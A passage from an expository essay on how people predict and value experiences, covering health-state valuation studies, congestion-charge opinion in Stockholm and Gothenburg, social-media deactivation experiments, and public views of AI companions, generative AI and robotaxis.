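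The public underestimated how harmful problems with usual activities are compared with problems in walking. They also underestimated how much anxiety and depression spoil people's enjoyment of life and their relationships, compared with physical problems. The sample was small and well educated, and the researchers could not test whether the differences were due to chance. Patients' reports are also not purely factual, because someone who no longer expects to go out may call herself independent. Still, the test suggests that a briefing can aim to correct people's beliefs about the consequences and let them decide how much each one matters.

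### Recalling how one has adapted before

Exercises that widen people's attention work for small events. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that football fans predicted a win or a loss would affect their happiness less after they thought carefully about what else they would be doing. Similar exercises have been less successful for disability. In 2001, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked healthy people to think about the parts of life that a disability would not affect. Doing so did not raise their ratings of life with the disability, which counts against the focusing illusion as an explanation for the gap between their ratings and those of patients.

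Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson had more success in 2005 with an *adaptation exercise*. They asked people to remember an emotionally difficult event and consider how their feelings about it had changed. People who did this rated the quality of life with paraplegia more highly.

Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, tried a similar exercise with 359 people. They used a task called the *person trade-off*, which asks how many people in one group a programme would have to save to do as much good as saving a given number in another. If someone thinks that saving 125 people with paraplegia is as good as saving 100 healthy people (invented figures), their value for life with paraplegia is 100/125 = 0.8. The exercise raised this value, whether the people to be saved were already paralysed or would be newly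 paralysed, and nearly eliminated the difference between the two cases. People who haven't thought about adaptation apparently treat new paralysis as worse than long-standing paralysis, and the exercise reminded them that new paralysis becomes long-standing.

The exercise had no such effect when the same researchers asked people what they themselves would sacrifice. In *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008) asked 1,117 Americans to value paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation, a colostomy and severe pain by time trade-off or standard gamble. Half of them did the adaptation exercise first, and their values did not differ reliably from the other half's. An earlier summary of the experiment with the same title (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005) gives average values of 0.73 for paraplegia and 0.84 for the amputation.

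The researchers suggest that thinking about adaptation changes how people expect an illness to feel (predicted utility) but not how much they would give up to avoid it (decision utility). But respondents who thought that a condition would become more upsetting over time gave it a lower value, so beliefs about adaptation and willingness to trade are related. The exercise may have been too weak to change many people's beliefs. The person trade-off may also have given a different result because it concerns other people, and respondents who had just thought about adaptation may have become reluctant to rank disabled people's lives below other people's.

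### Listening to patients

People learn little about how others manage a particular illness by remembering a past break-up. McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010), in *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, instead used recordings of people with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that causes painful, swollen joints. They interviewed 200 people in two South Yorkshire towns. Half the respondents first read descriptions of mild, moderate and severe arthritis that did not name the disease, and valued each state by comparing 25 years in it with a shorter time in full health. They then heard three recordings, discussed them with the interviewer and valued the same states again.

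In one recording, a woman says she hid her illness from her family and once took five minutes to get out of a chair. Another patient took up swimming and now goes every weekday morning. A third says people can be angry about arthritis, give in to it or come to terms with it, and recommends the last.

| | Before the recordings | After the recordings | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild arthritis** | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
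| **Moderate arthritis** | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| **Severe arthritis** | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The recordings brought the public's values closer to patients' values for moderate and severe arthritis, though a large gap remained for severe arthritis. For mild arthritis, the public had already agreed with patients, and the recordings raised the public's value about 0.06 above the patients' value. That difference may not be exact, because the patients' values come from a separate study. If the recordings had only corrected mistakes, the public's value for mild arthritis should have stayed roughly the same. The rise across all three states suggests that the recordings partly gave people a more positive view of the illness in general.

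The researchers worried that respondents might change their answers to please the interviewer, so the other 100 people heard the recordings before valuing anything. Their first answers (0.87, 0.66 and 0.36) did not differ reliably from the second answers of the group in the table, so people probably didn't raise their values just because they were asked twice. But both groups heard the same recordings from an interviewer who evidently thought they were important, and the comparison can't show whether this affected their answers.

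McTaggart Cowan and colleagues then showed this second group the values that patients had given. Only the value for severe arthritis changed reliably, rising from 0.36 to 0.42, still far below the patients' 0.66. Participants may have doubted the patients' values, or they may have understood them and cared more than patients did about being able to climb stairs.

Younger and healthier respondents were more likely to raise their values. An average for the whole sample therefore doesn't show that a briefing works better on some people than on others. A health service using the new values would be relying mainly on the people who changed their minds.

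### Wearing the condition

Simulation is meant to replace descriptions with experience. Aballéa and Tsuchiya (2007), in *Seeing and doing*, asked 33 people in Sheffield to put on plastic spectacles that imitated mild or severe sight loss, or sight after an operation. They wore each pair for about a minute while they walked around an unfamiliar room and looked at books and out of the window. Then they took the spectacles off and valued the condition by time trade-off.

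Some respondents couldn't imagine having impaired sight and no other health problems, as the task required. The spectacles made the experience so vivid that people with a bad back pictured having impaired sight as well as a bad back. The researchers noticed this after about a dozen interviews and devised a new version, in which people valued impaired sight in addition to their existing health problems. Nineteen people answered the original version and fourteen answered the new one.

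In the new version, calculating the value of impaired sight takes two steps. Suppose a man thinks that ten years in his present health are as good as eight in full health, which gives his present health a value of 0.8. He also thinks that ten years in his present health with impaired sight are as good as five in his present health without it. His present health combined with impaired sight is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Adding back the 0.2 he has already lost to other problems gives 0.6 for impaired sight alone, assuming the two losses add together.

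The average value for severe sight loss was 0.30 in the original version and 0.50 in the new one. Different people answered each version, but the gap shows that answers can depend heavily on what respondents think they are valuing, even when they have just looked through the same lenses.

Before valuing each condition, respondents filled in a health questionnaire with the spectacles on. For severe sight loss, 79% said they would be unable to do their usual activities and 42% said they were extremely anxious or depressed. By contrast, the men with inherited eye disease told researchers that they did the laundry, cooked and took the bus. Wearing the spectacles for a minute may imitate losing one's sight fairly well, but it is too short a time for respondents to learn how to live with the loss.

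The study did not include patients, so it can't show whether the spectacles brought people's answers closer to patients' answers. In *Valuing Condition-Specific Health States Using Simulation Contact Lenses*, Czoski-Murray, Carlton and colleagues fitted 108 healthy people with contact lenses that imitated macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and compared their values with those of 209 patients. The two sets of values differed significantly for the same loss of sight, and the healthy participants appeared to see larger differences between mild and severe stages. The patients were considerably older, which might explain part of these differences.

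NICE has nevertheless used values from people wearing contact lenses that simulate macular degeneration in its appraisals. Butt, Crossland and colleagues (2015) sum up the problem as "a different reality" in the subtitle of *Simulation contact lenses for AMD health state utility values in NICE appraisals*. Simulations can even get the visual effect wrong. People with macular degeneration have objected to pictures that show it as a black blob in the middle of a scene, and designers have rarely asked people with sight loss to check their simulations. Shen, Barbareschi and colleagues, in *Rehearsal For Ageing*, note the criticism that such exercises can reinforce a stereotype of disability as suffering, because participants experience the difficulty without the surroundings and habits that shape a disabled person's life.

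Simulation could therefore help a sighted person understand which street signs a partially sighted person can read, but it is a poor guide to how good that person's life is. For many conditions, such as severe pain, simulating more than a mild version would be unethical.

### Virtual landscapes

A landscape is easier to simulate than an illness because looking at it is a large part of experiencing it. Most discrete choice experiments would describe a changed coastline in a table of numbers. Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009), in *Reducing gain-loss asymmetry*, gave some respondents such a table and showed others the same information in a computer-generated view of the coast. The second group flew over the landscape along a fixed path and could not explore it.

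Respondents who saw the virtual coast still wanted more money to accept a loss than they would pay for an equal gain, but the gap was smaller than among those who saw the table. In an earlier working paper, Bateman, Jones and colleagues report that the difference between gains and losses was roughly twice as large with numbers alone as with pictures. In the later article, Bateman and colleagues tentatively suggest that respondents who struggle to judge a table of numbers fall back on a simple rule that losses are bad, while those who can see the change need that rule less.

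This is good evidence that pictures make people's answers more consistent, but it isn't evidence that people who later lived beside the altered coast would agree with those answers. A picture can also mislead in ways that a table can't, because someone has to choose the weather, season and viewpoint, and a picture of a salt marsh leaves out the smell.

Researchers have tested other virtual environments against facts. In 2009, Stephen Fiore and colleagues found that a three-dimensional simulation gave people more accurate beliefs about the risk of forest fires. Market researchers have used a related technique, *information acceleration*, which shows customers a virtual version of an unfamiliar product, and have found it useful for forecasting demand. These forecasts can be checked against actual sales, but they predict only what people will choose, and buyers may still be disappointed with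 a product that sells well.

### Using a stranger's report as a prediction

People can also ask someone who has already had an experience instead of imagining it themselves. In 2009, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues compared the two approaches in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*. Students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Those who knew only how much another student had enjoyed a date with the same person made more accurate predictions than those who had information about the person. The researchers found the same with 88 students who predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them. Most people expected information about the event itself to be more useful.

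A simple calculation shows why a stranger's report can be so useful, and when it should fail. Suppose people's reactions to an outcome have a standard deviation of σ. If someone predicts her own reaction from the average report of n people, chosen at random and independent of each other, her typical error is

√(b² + σ² + σ²/n),

where b is how far those people's average reaction differs from that of people like her. Healthy people in the dialysis study expected an average mood of −0.38, while patients reported 0.70, so imagination had a bias of 1.08. Assume that σ is 0.7 (an invented figure) and that anyone who relies on imagination predicts −0.38.

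| Basis for the prediction | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination | 1.08 | 1.29 |
| Report of one similar patient | 0 | 0.99 |
| Average report of ten similar patients | 0 | 0.73 |
| Average report of ten patients who react very differently | 1.5 | 1.67 |

Even one patient's report is a better guide here than imagination, because healthy people's guesses are so far off on average, and ten reports are better still. But if the patients differ in a way that matters from the person imagining the outcome, asking more of them barely helps, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not bias. Gilbert's students asked other students at the same university, which kept the bias small.

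Testimony can also fail because the outcome itself has changed. A translator who was among the first to use an AI system may report that it doubled her income, since she could finish twice as much work at the old price. Once every translator uses one, the price may fall, and a newcomer who relied on her report would be disappointed, even if the two had identical tastes. Her report accurately describes being an early user, but the newcomer needs to know what using the system is like once everyone has it. If a system has changed what its users value, their reports also have the same weakness as the testimony of Paul's vampires.

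Researchers can add a short form of testimony to the descriptions in a survey. *Sick but satisfied* reports the effect of adding to a description of poor health how satisfied the person would be with her health or life. Respondents who read that satisfaction was high became more willing to choose a longer life in poor health. Those who read that satisfaction with health was low became more willing to die sooner in full health, except when the description already included extreme pain. Such additions make people's choices better informed only if they match how satisfied real patients in that state are.

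### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

The remedies so far involve each respondent alone. Deliberation adds other people, time and the chance to question experts. In a *deliberative poll*, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to an event, in person or online. Participants receive briefing material that sets out competing arguments. They discuss it in small groups with trained moderators and agree on questions to ask a panel of experts who disagree with each other. At the end, participants answer the original survey again in private. Researchers compare the changes in their answers with those of a similar group that did not attend, which shows how much of the change is due to the event.

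A *citizens' assembly* also selects ordinary people by lottery, usually so that they match the population in age, sex and education. It meets for longer, often over several weekends, and produces recommendations, while a deliberative poll produces only a second set of individual answers. A *citizens' jury* is a smaller version. Brazier and colleagues point out that a jury's recommendation doesn't normally show how strongly its members prefer one outcome to another. They suggest that members could complete a time trade-off before hearing evidence and again after discussion. As of 2017, they knew of no jury that had valued states of health.

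Discussion alone may not change valuations. In one study, 15 members of the public valued 41 states of health by standard gamble, five times over six months. The group discussed its answers, and members could then revise them. Their values did not change significantly, although they said the discussion reassured them. Nobody had told them how patients valued the same states or how patients adapt, and people who share a mistaken idea of an illness can discuss it for months without noticing the mistake.

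In October 2023, Meta and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University ran a much larger deliberation about AI. In an online forum, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should behave. After deliberating, most participants accepted that chatbots could be human-like, as long as users were informed.

That result is a considered preference about a rule. It would be a mistake to treat it as a prediction that people will be content with human-like chatbots after years of using them, especially as today's systems are far more capable than those of 2023. A deliberative poll can include factual questions to test whether participants know more at the end, and can repeat the survey some months later to test whether their answers are more stable. Researchers would have to wait until people had the experience, and then ask them, to find out whether deliberation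 had brought the answers closer to what people think afterwards. Deliberation might even move the answers further away. If the experts on the panel all overestimate how disturbing a technology will be, well-briefed participants will share the error and may hold it more firmly than before.

Deliberation is still useful for questions that experience can't settle. Who should be liable when an AI system gives bad medical advice, for example, is partly a question of fairness. On such questions, a stable and well-informed view may be all one could want from the public. Deliberation is less useful for predicting how much a person will mind being treated by a machine.

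### Judging scenarios

A *scenario* describes how events might unfold, in enough detail for a reader to picture daily life. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Julia Barnett, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos used scenarios to study a transparency rule in the European Union's AI Act, which requires disclosure when AI has generated certain content. They had the language model GPT-4 write short stories about harms from AI-generated media, then rewrite each story with the rule in force. A sample of 234 people rated the stories on how severe and plausible the harm was, how many people it would affect, and how much it would fall on vulnerable groups.

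The ratings suggested that people expected the rule to reduce harms to work and well-being but to do little for social cohesion or security. A story can show consequences that a survey question about "AI transparency" would not, such as a journalist losing readers to a website of machine-written articles. Readers can also compare the same story with and without the rule, so they don't have to judge a policy in the abstract.

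But the language model, not the participants, predicted what the rule would do when it wrote the second version of each story. The participants judged the result. If the stories showed readers noticing labels on AI-generated articles when real readers would not, the ratings would overstate how effective labels are. Plausibility ratings are only a partial safeguard, because people find a detailed and coherent story easy to believe. Yet adding details can only make a story less likely to come true, since each one is another thing that has to happen.

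Researchers can avoid some of this by asking people to write the scenarios themselves. This shows which consequences come to mind without prompting, and people in different jobs will probably think of different ones. The method is better for finding outcomes that a survey should ask about than for learning how people would value them. A woman's story about losing her job to a machine shows what worries her, but not how she would feel two years after losing it.

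### Does a briefing correct people or steer them?

The recordings in the arthritis study came from a website meant to support patients, and McTaggart Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured hopeful stories. They ask whether researchers should present only patients who have adapted fully, or also include those who have adapted badly or in ways others would not admire. They see an advantage in showing the whole range, because respondents can decide for themselves which kinds of adaptation should count.

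Stolk and van Nooten (2005) argue that *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*. For example, if a woman is in good spirits now after three miserable years, a briefing that describes only her present mood leaves out those years and whether she recovered by learning new skills or by giving up her ambitions.

The briefing should also cover equipment and surroundings. *Perceptions of the impact of disability and impairment on health* reports that able-bodied young people judged an impairment differently depending on whether the person had adapted to it, for example with assistive technology.

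Some checks can help researchers tell whether a briefing has corrected respondents' judgments or steered them. Researchers can ask factual questions before and after the briefing, as Karimi and colleagues' approach would allow. If a respondent's values change but her beliefs about the consequences don't, the briefing has probably worked through mood or social pressure. Researchers can also include a health condition that the public already values much as patients do, since its value should stay the same after the briefing. The mild state in the arthritis study happened to be such a condition, but its value rose.

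Another check is to have people with opposing views write separate briefings and randomly assign each respondent to read one. How much the groups' values differ afterwards shows how much the result depends on who wrote the briefing. This would be particularly useful for deliberations about AI, because companies, their critics and governments all have reasons to want particular answers, and the organization that pays for the event may also sell the product being discussed.

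Readers who doubt a briefing about an illness can compare it with what patients report. No one has lived in a society where machines do most of the work, so a briefing about one has to rely on forecasts. Experts disagree about whether people in such a society would be idle and poor or would have time for everything they now put off. Two groups of respondents could each read a different forecast, discuss it carefully and give stable answers that were far apart. Researchers would then know how people value two imagined societies, but not which one people would actually live in.

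## How do valuations change once people live with a new technology or policy?

Road pricing is one of the few transport policies for which researchers have measured public support before and after it was introduced. In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city on weekdays. About two-thirds of residents with an opinion opposed the charge just before it began, and about two-thirds supported it five years later. Residents may have found the charge better than they expected, in which case their later answers correct their earlier ones. They may also have simply got used to it.

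### Stockholm's change of mind

Stockholm's congestion charge started as a trial, which the small Green party had demanded in return for supporting the national government. The trial broke the mayor's promise, made before the 2002 election, that there would be no charge, and newspapers were hostile when it began. Traffic across the toll ring then fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30–50%. The trial ended shortly before a referendum in September 2006, in which 53% voted to keep the charge, and it returned permanently in 2007. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys from these years.

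| Survey | Would vote for the charge, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|
| 2004, with the trial planned | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006, four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007, after the permanent return | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |

Each survey had a new sample, and the 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was about 3 percentage points higher than in the whole county. Leaving out undecided people also makes the gain in support between 2006 and 2007 look larger. Supporters rose only from 48% to 52% of everyone surveyed, while opponents fell from 43% to 28% and the undecided grew from 8% to 19%. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from opponents becoming undecided.

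Eliasson finds little evidence for the usual explanation that residents came to support the charge because they saw it reduce traffic. The share who believed that it reduced congestion rose only slightly in 2006 and was back to about its 2004 level by 2010, but support for the charge stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid the charge often, support rose from 15% to 53%.

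Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010), in *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, reach the opposite conclusion, that acceptance rose because people experienced the charge's benefits. They used questionnaires that Stockholm residents completed before and after the trial. Afterwards, respondents thought the charge had done more to reduce parking problems, congestion and pollution than they had expected, and had cost them less. But someone who came to accept the charge for other reasons may also judge its effects more favourably, and we can't tell from the questionnaires which change came first. Visible benefits may have helped in the first months, but they don't explain acceptance in 2011 well, because fewer people believed in them by then.

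People's beliefs in 2011 were also a poor guide to the charge's effects, because the measured fall in traffic had lasted. Every year, 20–25% of Stockholm's workforce changed jobs or started work and 15–20% of the population moved house, so fewer and fewer people could compare their journey with the same journey before the charge.

Drivers had trouble describing even their own behaviour. In spring 2006, 24% of car owners said they were driving across the toll ring less often. Eliasson estimates that their answers imply a fall of 5–10% in car trips, whereas private trips had fallen by about 30%. A standard transport model came closer, predicting a 16% fall in traffic over the charged hours, compared with an actual fall of 20%.

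People forgot their earlier opinions as well. The share intending to vote yes, with undecided people included, rose by 19 percentage points between 2005 and 2006. Yet in a 2007 survey, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. A researcher who relied only on residents' memories would have missed much of the change.

### Gothenburg's test of the explanations

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013, and this time researchers had prepared a survey to find out why opinions might change. They asked one random sample the same questions in November 2012 that they asked another a year later. Support rose from 33% to 50%, again excluding the undecided (Hess and Börjesson, 2017, *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*).

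The surveys asked what respondents thought the charge did, how much they paid or expected to pay, and what they thought about related matters such as taxes and the environment. Statistical models then estimated how strongly each answer went with support. In simplified form, the contribution of a belief to the change in support is

weight of the belief × (average belief in 2013 − average belief in 2012).

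A belief can strongly influence people's opinions in both years without explaining any of the change in those opinions, if the belief stays the same. *Scandinavian Toll Cordons' Effects* (Franklin, Eliasson and colleagues, 2016) gives the results.

| Possible reason for the rise in support | Share of the change it explains |
|---|---|
| Benefits were larger than people expected | None (belief in benefits fell) |
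| Drawbacks were smaller than people expected | At most 9% |
| Better public transport came with the charge | 2% |
| Views on related issues changed | About 11% |
| People came to see the charge as a different kind of policy | No evidence within one year |
| Losses weigh more than gains | No evidence |
| People accept whatever is already in place | More than two-thirds |

Loss aversion could make the same person oppose both the introduction of a charge and its removal. Suppose a driver would pay $2 a day and save time worth $1.50 to her, and losses count twice as much as gains (invented figures). Before the charge begins, she values it at 1.50 − 2 × 2 = −2.50. Once she is used to it, she values its abolition at 2 − 2 × 1.50 = −1. If loss aversion explained the change in attitudes in Gothenburg, people who paid a lot should have changed their minds more than people who paid little or nothing,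 but the two groups changed by similar amounts.

The largest share in the table needs more caution than the others because the researchers did not measure acceptance of the status quo directly. They attributed to it whatever the other explanations left over, which could also include resignation or an effect that no survey question captured. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2014) calls it "status quo bias", but preferring the existing arrangement isn't always a bias. A family that has organised its mornings around free roads has a reason to resist the charge, and once it has reorganised them around the charge, it has a similar reason to resist another change.

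The finding that benefits explain none of the change is more certain than the finding about drawbacks, since belief in the benefits fell while support rose. People who warm to a charge may stop noticing its drawbacks, so Franklin and colleagues treat 9% as an upper limit. *The road to acceptance* (Schuitema, Jakobsson Bergstad and colleagues, 2016) followed a separate panel of 4,738 respondents in Gothenburg, surveying them twice before the charge and once after. These respondents also became more favourable, so the rise was not just due to differences in who answered each survey. They found the system easier to use and its outcomes less bad than they had expected, although their attitudes depended more on their values than on specific outcomes.

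Approval of the charge also rose without any sign that travel had become more pleasant. In Gothenburg, the charge did not affect travel satisfaction among the people subject to it, according to Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons learned from the implementation in Gothenburg* (2017). Opinion improved both among people who changed how they travelled and among those who kept driving and paid. A vote or an attitude is closer to a decision utility than to a report of how the journey feels, and in this case only attitudes changed. Franklin and colleagues see a problem for democracy, because voters might reject a policy beforehand and keep it afterwards only because it exists. Their later approval doesn't settle which vote should count, because the policy helped shape that approval.

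Familiarity does not guarantee lasting support either. A majority in Gothenburg voted against the congestion charge in a referendum in autumn 2014, apparently in large part because the revenue would help pay for an unpopular railway tunnel. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support over the longer term rose in Stockholm and declined in Gothenburg. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* describes an early rise in support, followed by a slight decline after the cities revised their systems. People who accept a charge may not accept a larger one.

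van Wee, Annema and van Barneveld (2023), in *Controversial policies*, list similar rises elsewhere. In London, average support went from 39% before the charge to 53.5% after it, and in Oslo the share of people with a positive view went from 28% to 40% a year after the tolls began. These cases probably overstate how reliably people come round. Lyon introduced road pricing in 1997 and soon abolished it because the public disliked it, so there was no established scheme for residents to get used to. A policy has to survive for some time before anyone can measure its long-term approval.

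### Paying people to leave Facebook

A citywide charge affects everyone at once, so it is hard to know what residents would have thought without it. Researchers can test the effect of a product that people use individually more cleanly, by taking it away from some users at random. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this with Facebook in the four weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2018.

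The researchers first asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. Each user then received an offer that did not depend on their answer, and had to accept it if it exceeded the amount they had named. Exaggerating could not raise the offer and could only make users miss out on money they would have been glad to take. Among users who had asked for less than $102, the researchers randomly chose who received $102 to deactivate and who received nothing and kept using Facebook. Later differences between these two groups are therefore due to leaving Facebook, not to the kind of person who wants to leave.

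The people who left spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. At the end of the four weeks, their well-being was about 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and other feelings. The researchers also texted participants to ask how they felt at that moment. Those answers also showed higher well-being, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so the evidence for an improvement comes mainly from people looking back over several weeks.

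The researchers then asked both groups how much money they would want for staying off Facebook for another four weeks. Those who had just done so asked for less, and they continued to use Facebook much less after the experiment. They may at first have overestimated how much they would miss it, as healthy people overestimate how miserable dialysis would make them. Or four weeks away may have weakened a habit, so that they wanted Facebook less than before and their first answer had been right at the time. Either way, Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual method of valuing free products, asking current users how much they would accept to give them up, may exaggerate the benefit.

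The result applies only to people who were willing to leave Facebook for less than $102, which excludes the users who expected to miss it most. Participants felt slightly better without Facebook but still wanted to be paid to give it up again. That is not necessarily inconsistent, since someone may want to follow the news or hear about a cousin's wedding even if doing so doesn't improve her mood.

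### Leaving alone and leaving together

Everyone who left Facebook for the experiment did so while most of their friends stayed. A student who deletes TikTok may enjoy the extra hour in her evening but find that she no longer understands the jokes at lunch. If everyone on campus deleted it, she would still have the extra hour and would not be left out of the jokes.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments comparing how American college students valued their own access to TikTok with how they valued access for everyone on campus. According to a summary by the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, users valued four weeks of their own access at $55 on average, or $39 if fewer other students on campus used the app. But they were willing to pay an average of $24 for everyone on campus, themselves included, to lose access.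 Including students who did not use TikTok raised that average to $43.

These answers make sense once three situations are kept apart. Let A be a user's well-being in dollars when everyone uses TikTok, B her well-being when only she has left, and C her well-being when everyone has left. Then

A − B = 55 and C − A = 24, so C − B = 55 + 24 = 79.

On average, users are $79 worse off being the only one without TikTok than being on a campus where no one has it. The standard measure of a product's value only compares having the app while others use it with being the only one without it. It therefore counts the harm that other people's use does to someone who has left as a benefit of the app.

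In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people use a product they would prefer not to exist. When they asked students why they used such a product, the most common answer was fear of missing out. The results for Instagram were similar. The experiments used real incentives, but the students were valuing a campus without TikTok before living on one, so the $24 is an ex ante preference and could be wrong. Another app might take TikTok's place within a week, or students might miss TikTok more than they expect.

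Following individuals more carefully could not correct this. However long researchers track a person who has left TikTok by herself, they learn about B, but the question about everyone leaving concerns C. Random assignment doesn't help if researchers assign individuals, because both groups live on the same campus. Whatever the app does to campus life affects both groups, so comparing them can't measure that effect.

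The same problem can make a product look too good or too bad. If a new app is useful only when many people have it, a lone user will report that it is useless. An early user's advantage, like the translator's doubled income, can also disappear once everyone has the product. To value a change that reaches everyone, researchers have to compare whole communities, for example by randomly choosing which schools ban phones. Stockholm's trial came closer to this than the Facebook experiment did, because residents experienced the city when every driver faced the charge, but it covered only one city, which was not chosen at random.

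### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Many people already use AI systems, so researchers can compare what people expect from them with what they later report. One example is companion chatbots, apps designed to act as a friend or partner. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In another part of the research, participants used a companion over a week and reported less loneliness after using it.

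People underestimated how much the conversations would help, just as people overestimated how bad dialysis would be and drivers overestimated how hard the toll system would be to use. But the forecasts about conversations covered only brief relief. Someone who enjoys a fifteen-minute conversation more than she expected has learned little about how a year of such conversations would affect her friendships.

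*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a longer trial, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a text chatbot or one of two voice chatbots, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialized less with other people and depended on the chatbot more. Voice chatbots at first seemed to limit loneliness and dependence better than text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

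The trial does not show that heavy use made people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. Everyone also used some kind of chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. The result is compatible with that of De Freitas and colleagues. A conversation can make someone less lonely that evening but take time from a friendship that would have made them less lonely a month later, and a rating taken straight after the conversation would record only the first effect.

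### AI at work

For workers, the most useful evidence comes from a German household survey that interviewed the same people year after year. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) used survey data from 2000 to 2020 to compare people in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after the technology spread. The study found no significant harm to well-being or mental health from working in an exposed occupation. When it instead measured exposure by workers' own reports of how much they dealt with AI, it found a small negative effect on satisfaction with life and work.

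The second measure is closer to what happens on the job, since two people in the same occupation may use very different tools. But it is also easier to distort, because an unhappy worker may be quicker to notice the software that monitors her. The data end two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they reflect earlier kinds of AI and provide very little evidence about today's. The study can show whether exposed workers became less satisfied, but not whether they had expected to, because it includes no forecasts.

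### What would users accept to give up generative AI?

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson have put a monetary value on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, with the same sort of question that Allcott and colleagues asked about Facebook. In a 2025 article, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, they report that American users would want an average of $98 to go without it for a month. With about 82 million users, that gives

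98 × 12 × 82 million ≈ $96 billion a year,

which matches the published $97 billion apart from rounding. Most of this benefit is missing from national income, because people use many of these tools for free or pay much less than the tools are worth to them.

Both social media experiments give reasons to doubt that the figure measures how much better off AI makes people. After a month without AI, users might ask for less to give it up again, as the Facebook users did, or for more, if they had to relearn how to do their work without it. The TikTok result raises a more serious problem. A copywriter may want $98 to give up AI for a month mainly because her competitors would still have it. If they all gave it up together, she might need much less, or might even pay for it to happen. The $98 is the equivalent of A − B, so multiplying it by 82 million people does not give the value of a society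 with AI compared with one without it.

To detect such a trap, the survey would also need to ask about everyone losing access at once. Generative AI could easily turn out not to be one. A person who uses a chatbot to understand a medical letter loses nothing when her neighbour does the same, and she may gain if her doctor uses one too.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are closer to the congestion charge because they affect people who never chose to use them. In polls by GrowSF, a local political group, support for robotaxis in San Francisco rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. This looks much like the shift in Stockholm, and the possible explanations are similar. Residents may have found the cars safer or more pleasant than they feared, or may have stopped thinking of them as a novelty.

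Respondents may also have been judging a different service. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her along the road. California then suspended Cruise's permit. Its rival Waymo opened its service to everyone in the city in June 2024. Each poll had different respondents, so the results can't show who changed their mind.

Eliasson's method would help separate the explanations. In Stockholm, support grew both among people without a car and among those who paid every day. If support for robotaxis has grown as much among people who have never ridden in one as among passengers, good journeys can't be the main reason. If it has grown mostly among passengers, their journeys may be the reason, although people who already liked the idea were probably the first to try it.

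### How few studies follow people from forecast to experience

These sources on AI measure different things, and only some of them follow the same people.

| | Same people followed? | Who chose the use of AI? | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **De Freitas and colleagues** | Yes, for a week | The researchers | Feelings of loneliness |
| **Fang and colleagues** | Yes, for four weeks | The researchers chose the chatbot, and participants chose how long to use it | Loneliness and habits, looking back |
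| **Giuntella and colleagues** | Yes, for years | Mostly employers | Satisfaction with life and work, and health |
| **Collis and Brynjolfsson** | No | Users | Choices between money and access |
| **San Francisco polls** | No | Companies offered the service, and passengers chose to ride | Opinions |

Few studies of AI ask people what they expect, give them the experience and then ask the same people again. Of the studies in the table, only the one by De Freitas and colleagues compares forecasts with experience, and it covers a short conversation. None of the studies compares what people expected from a year of living with an AI system to what they experienced.

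A city that is about to admit robotaxis could collect this evidence cheaply. It could ask a panel of residents how they expect to feel about the cars when they cross the street, then ask them at random moments during the first year how they feel, and finally ask how they would vote. Residents of a neighbouring city without robotaxis could answer the same questions for comparison. The first survey would have to take place before the cars arrived, because people can forget that they changed their minds, as residents of Stockholm had a year later.

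## What can surveys tell us about AI futures that nobody has lived in?

A city can survey its residents before and after robotaxis arrive. But nobody has spent years in a society where AI does most office work, so surveys about such a society can only record what people expect and prefer beforehand. The questions in these surveys also measure different things.

| Kind of answer | Example question about AI doing most office work | What the answer leaves open |
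|---|---|---|
| **Attitude** | Would this be good or bad? | What the person would give up to get it or avoid it |
| **Forecast** | Will it happen within ten years? | Whether she would welcome it |
| **Policy preference** | Should the government slow it down? | How much slowing it is worth to her |
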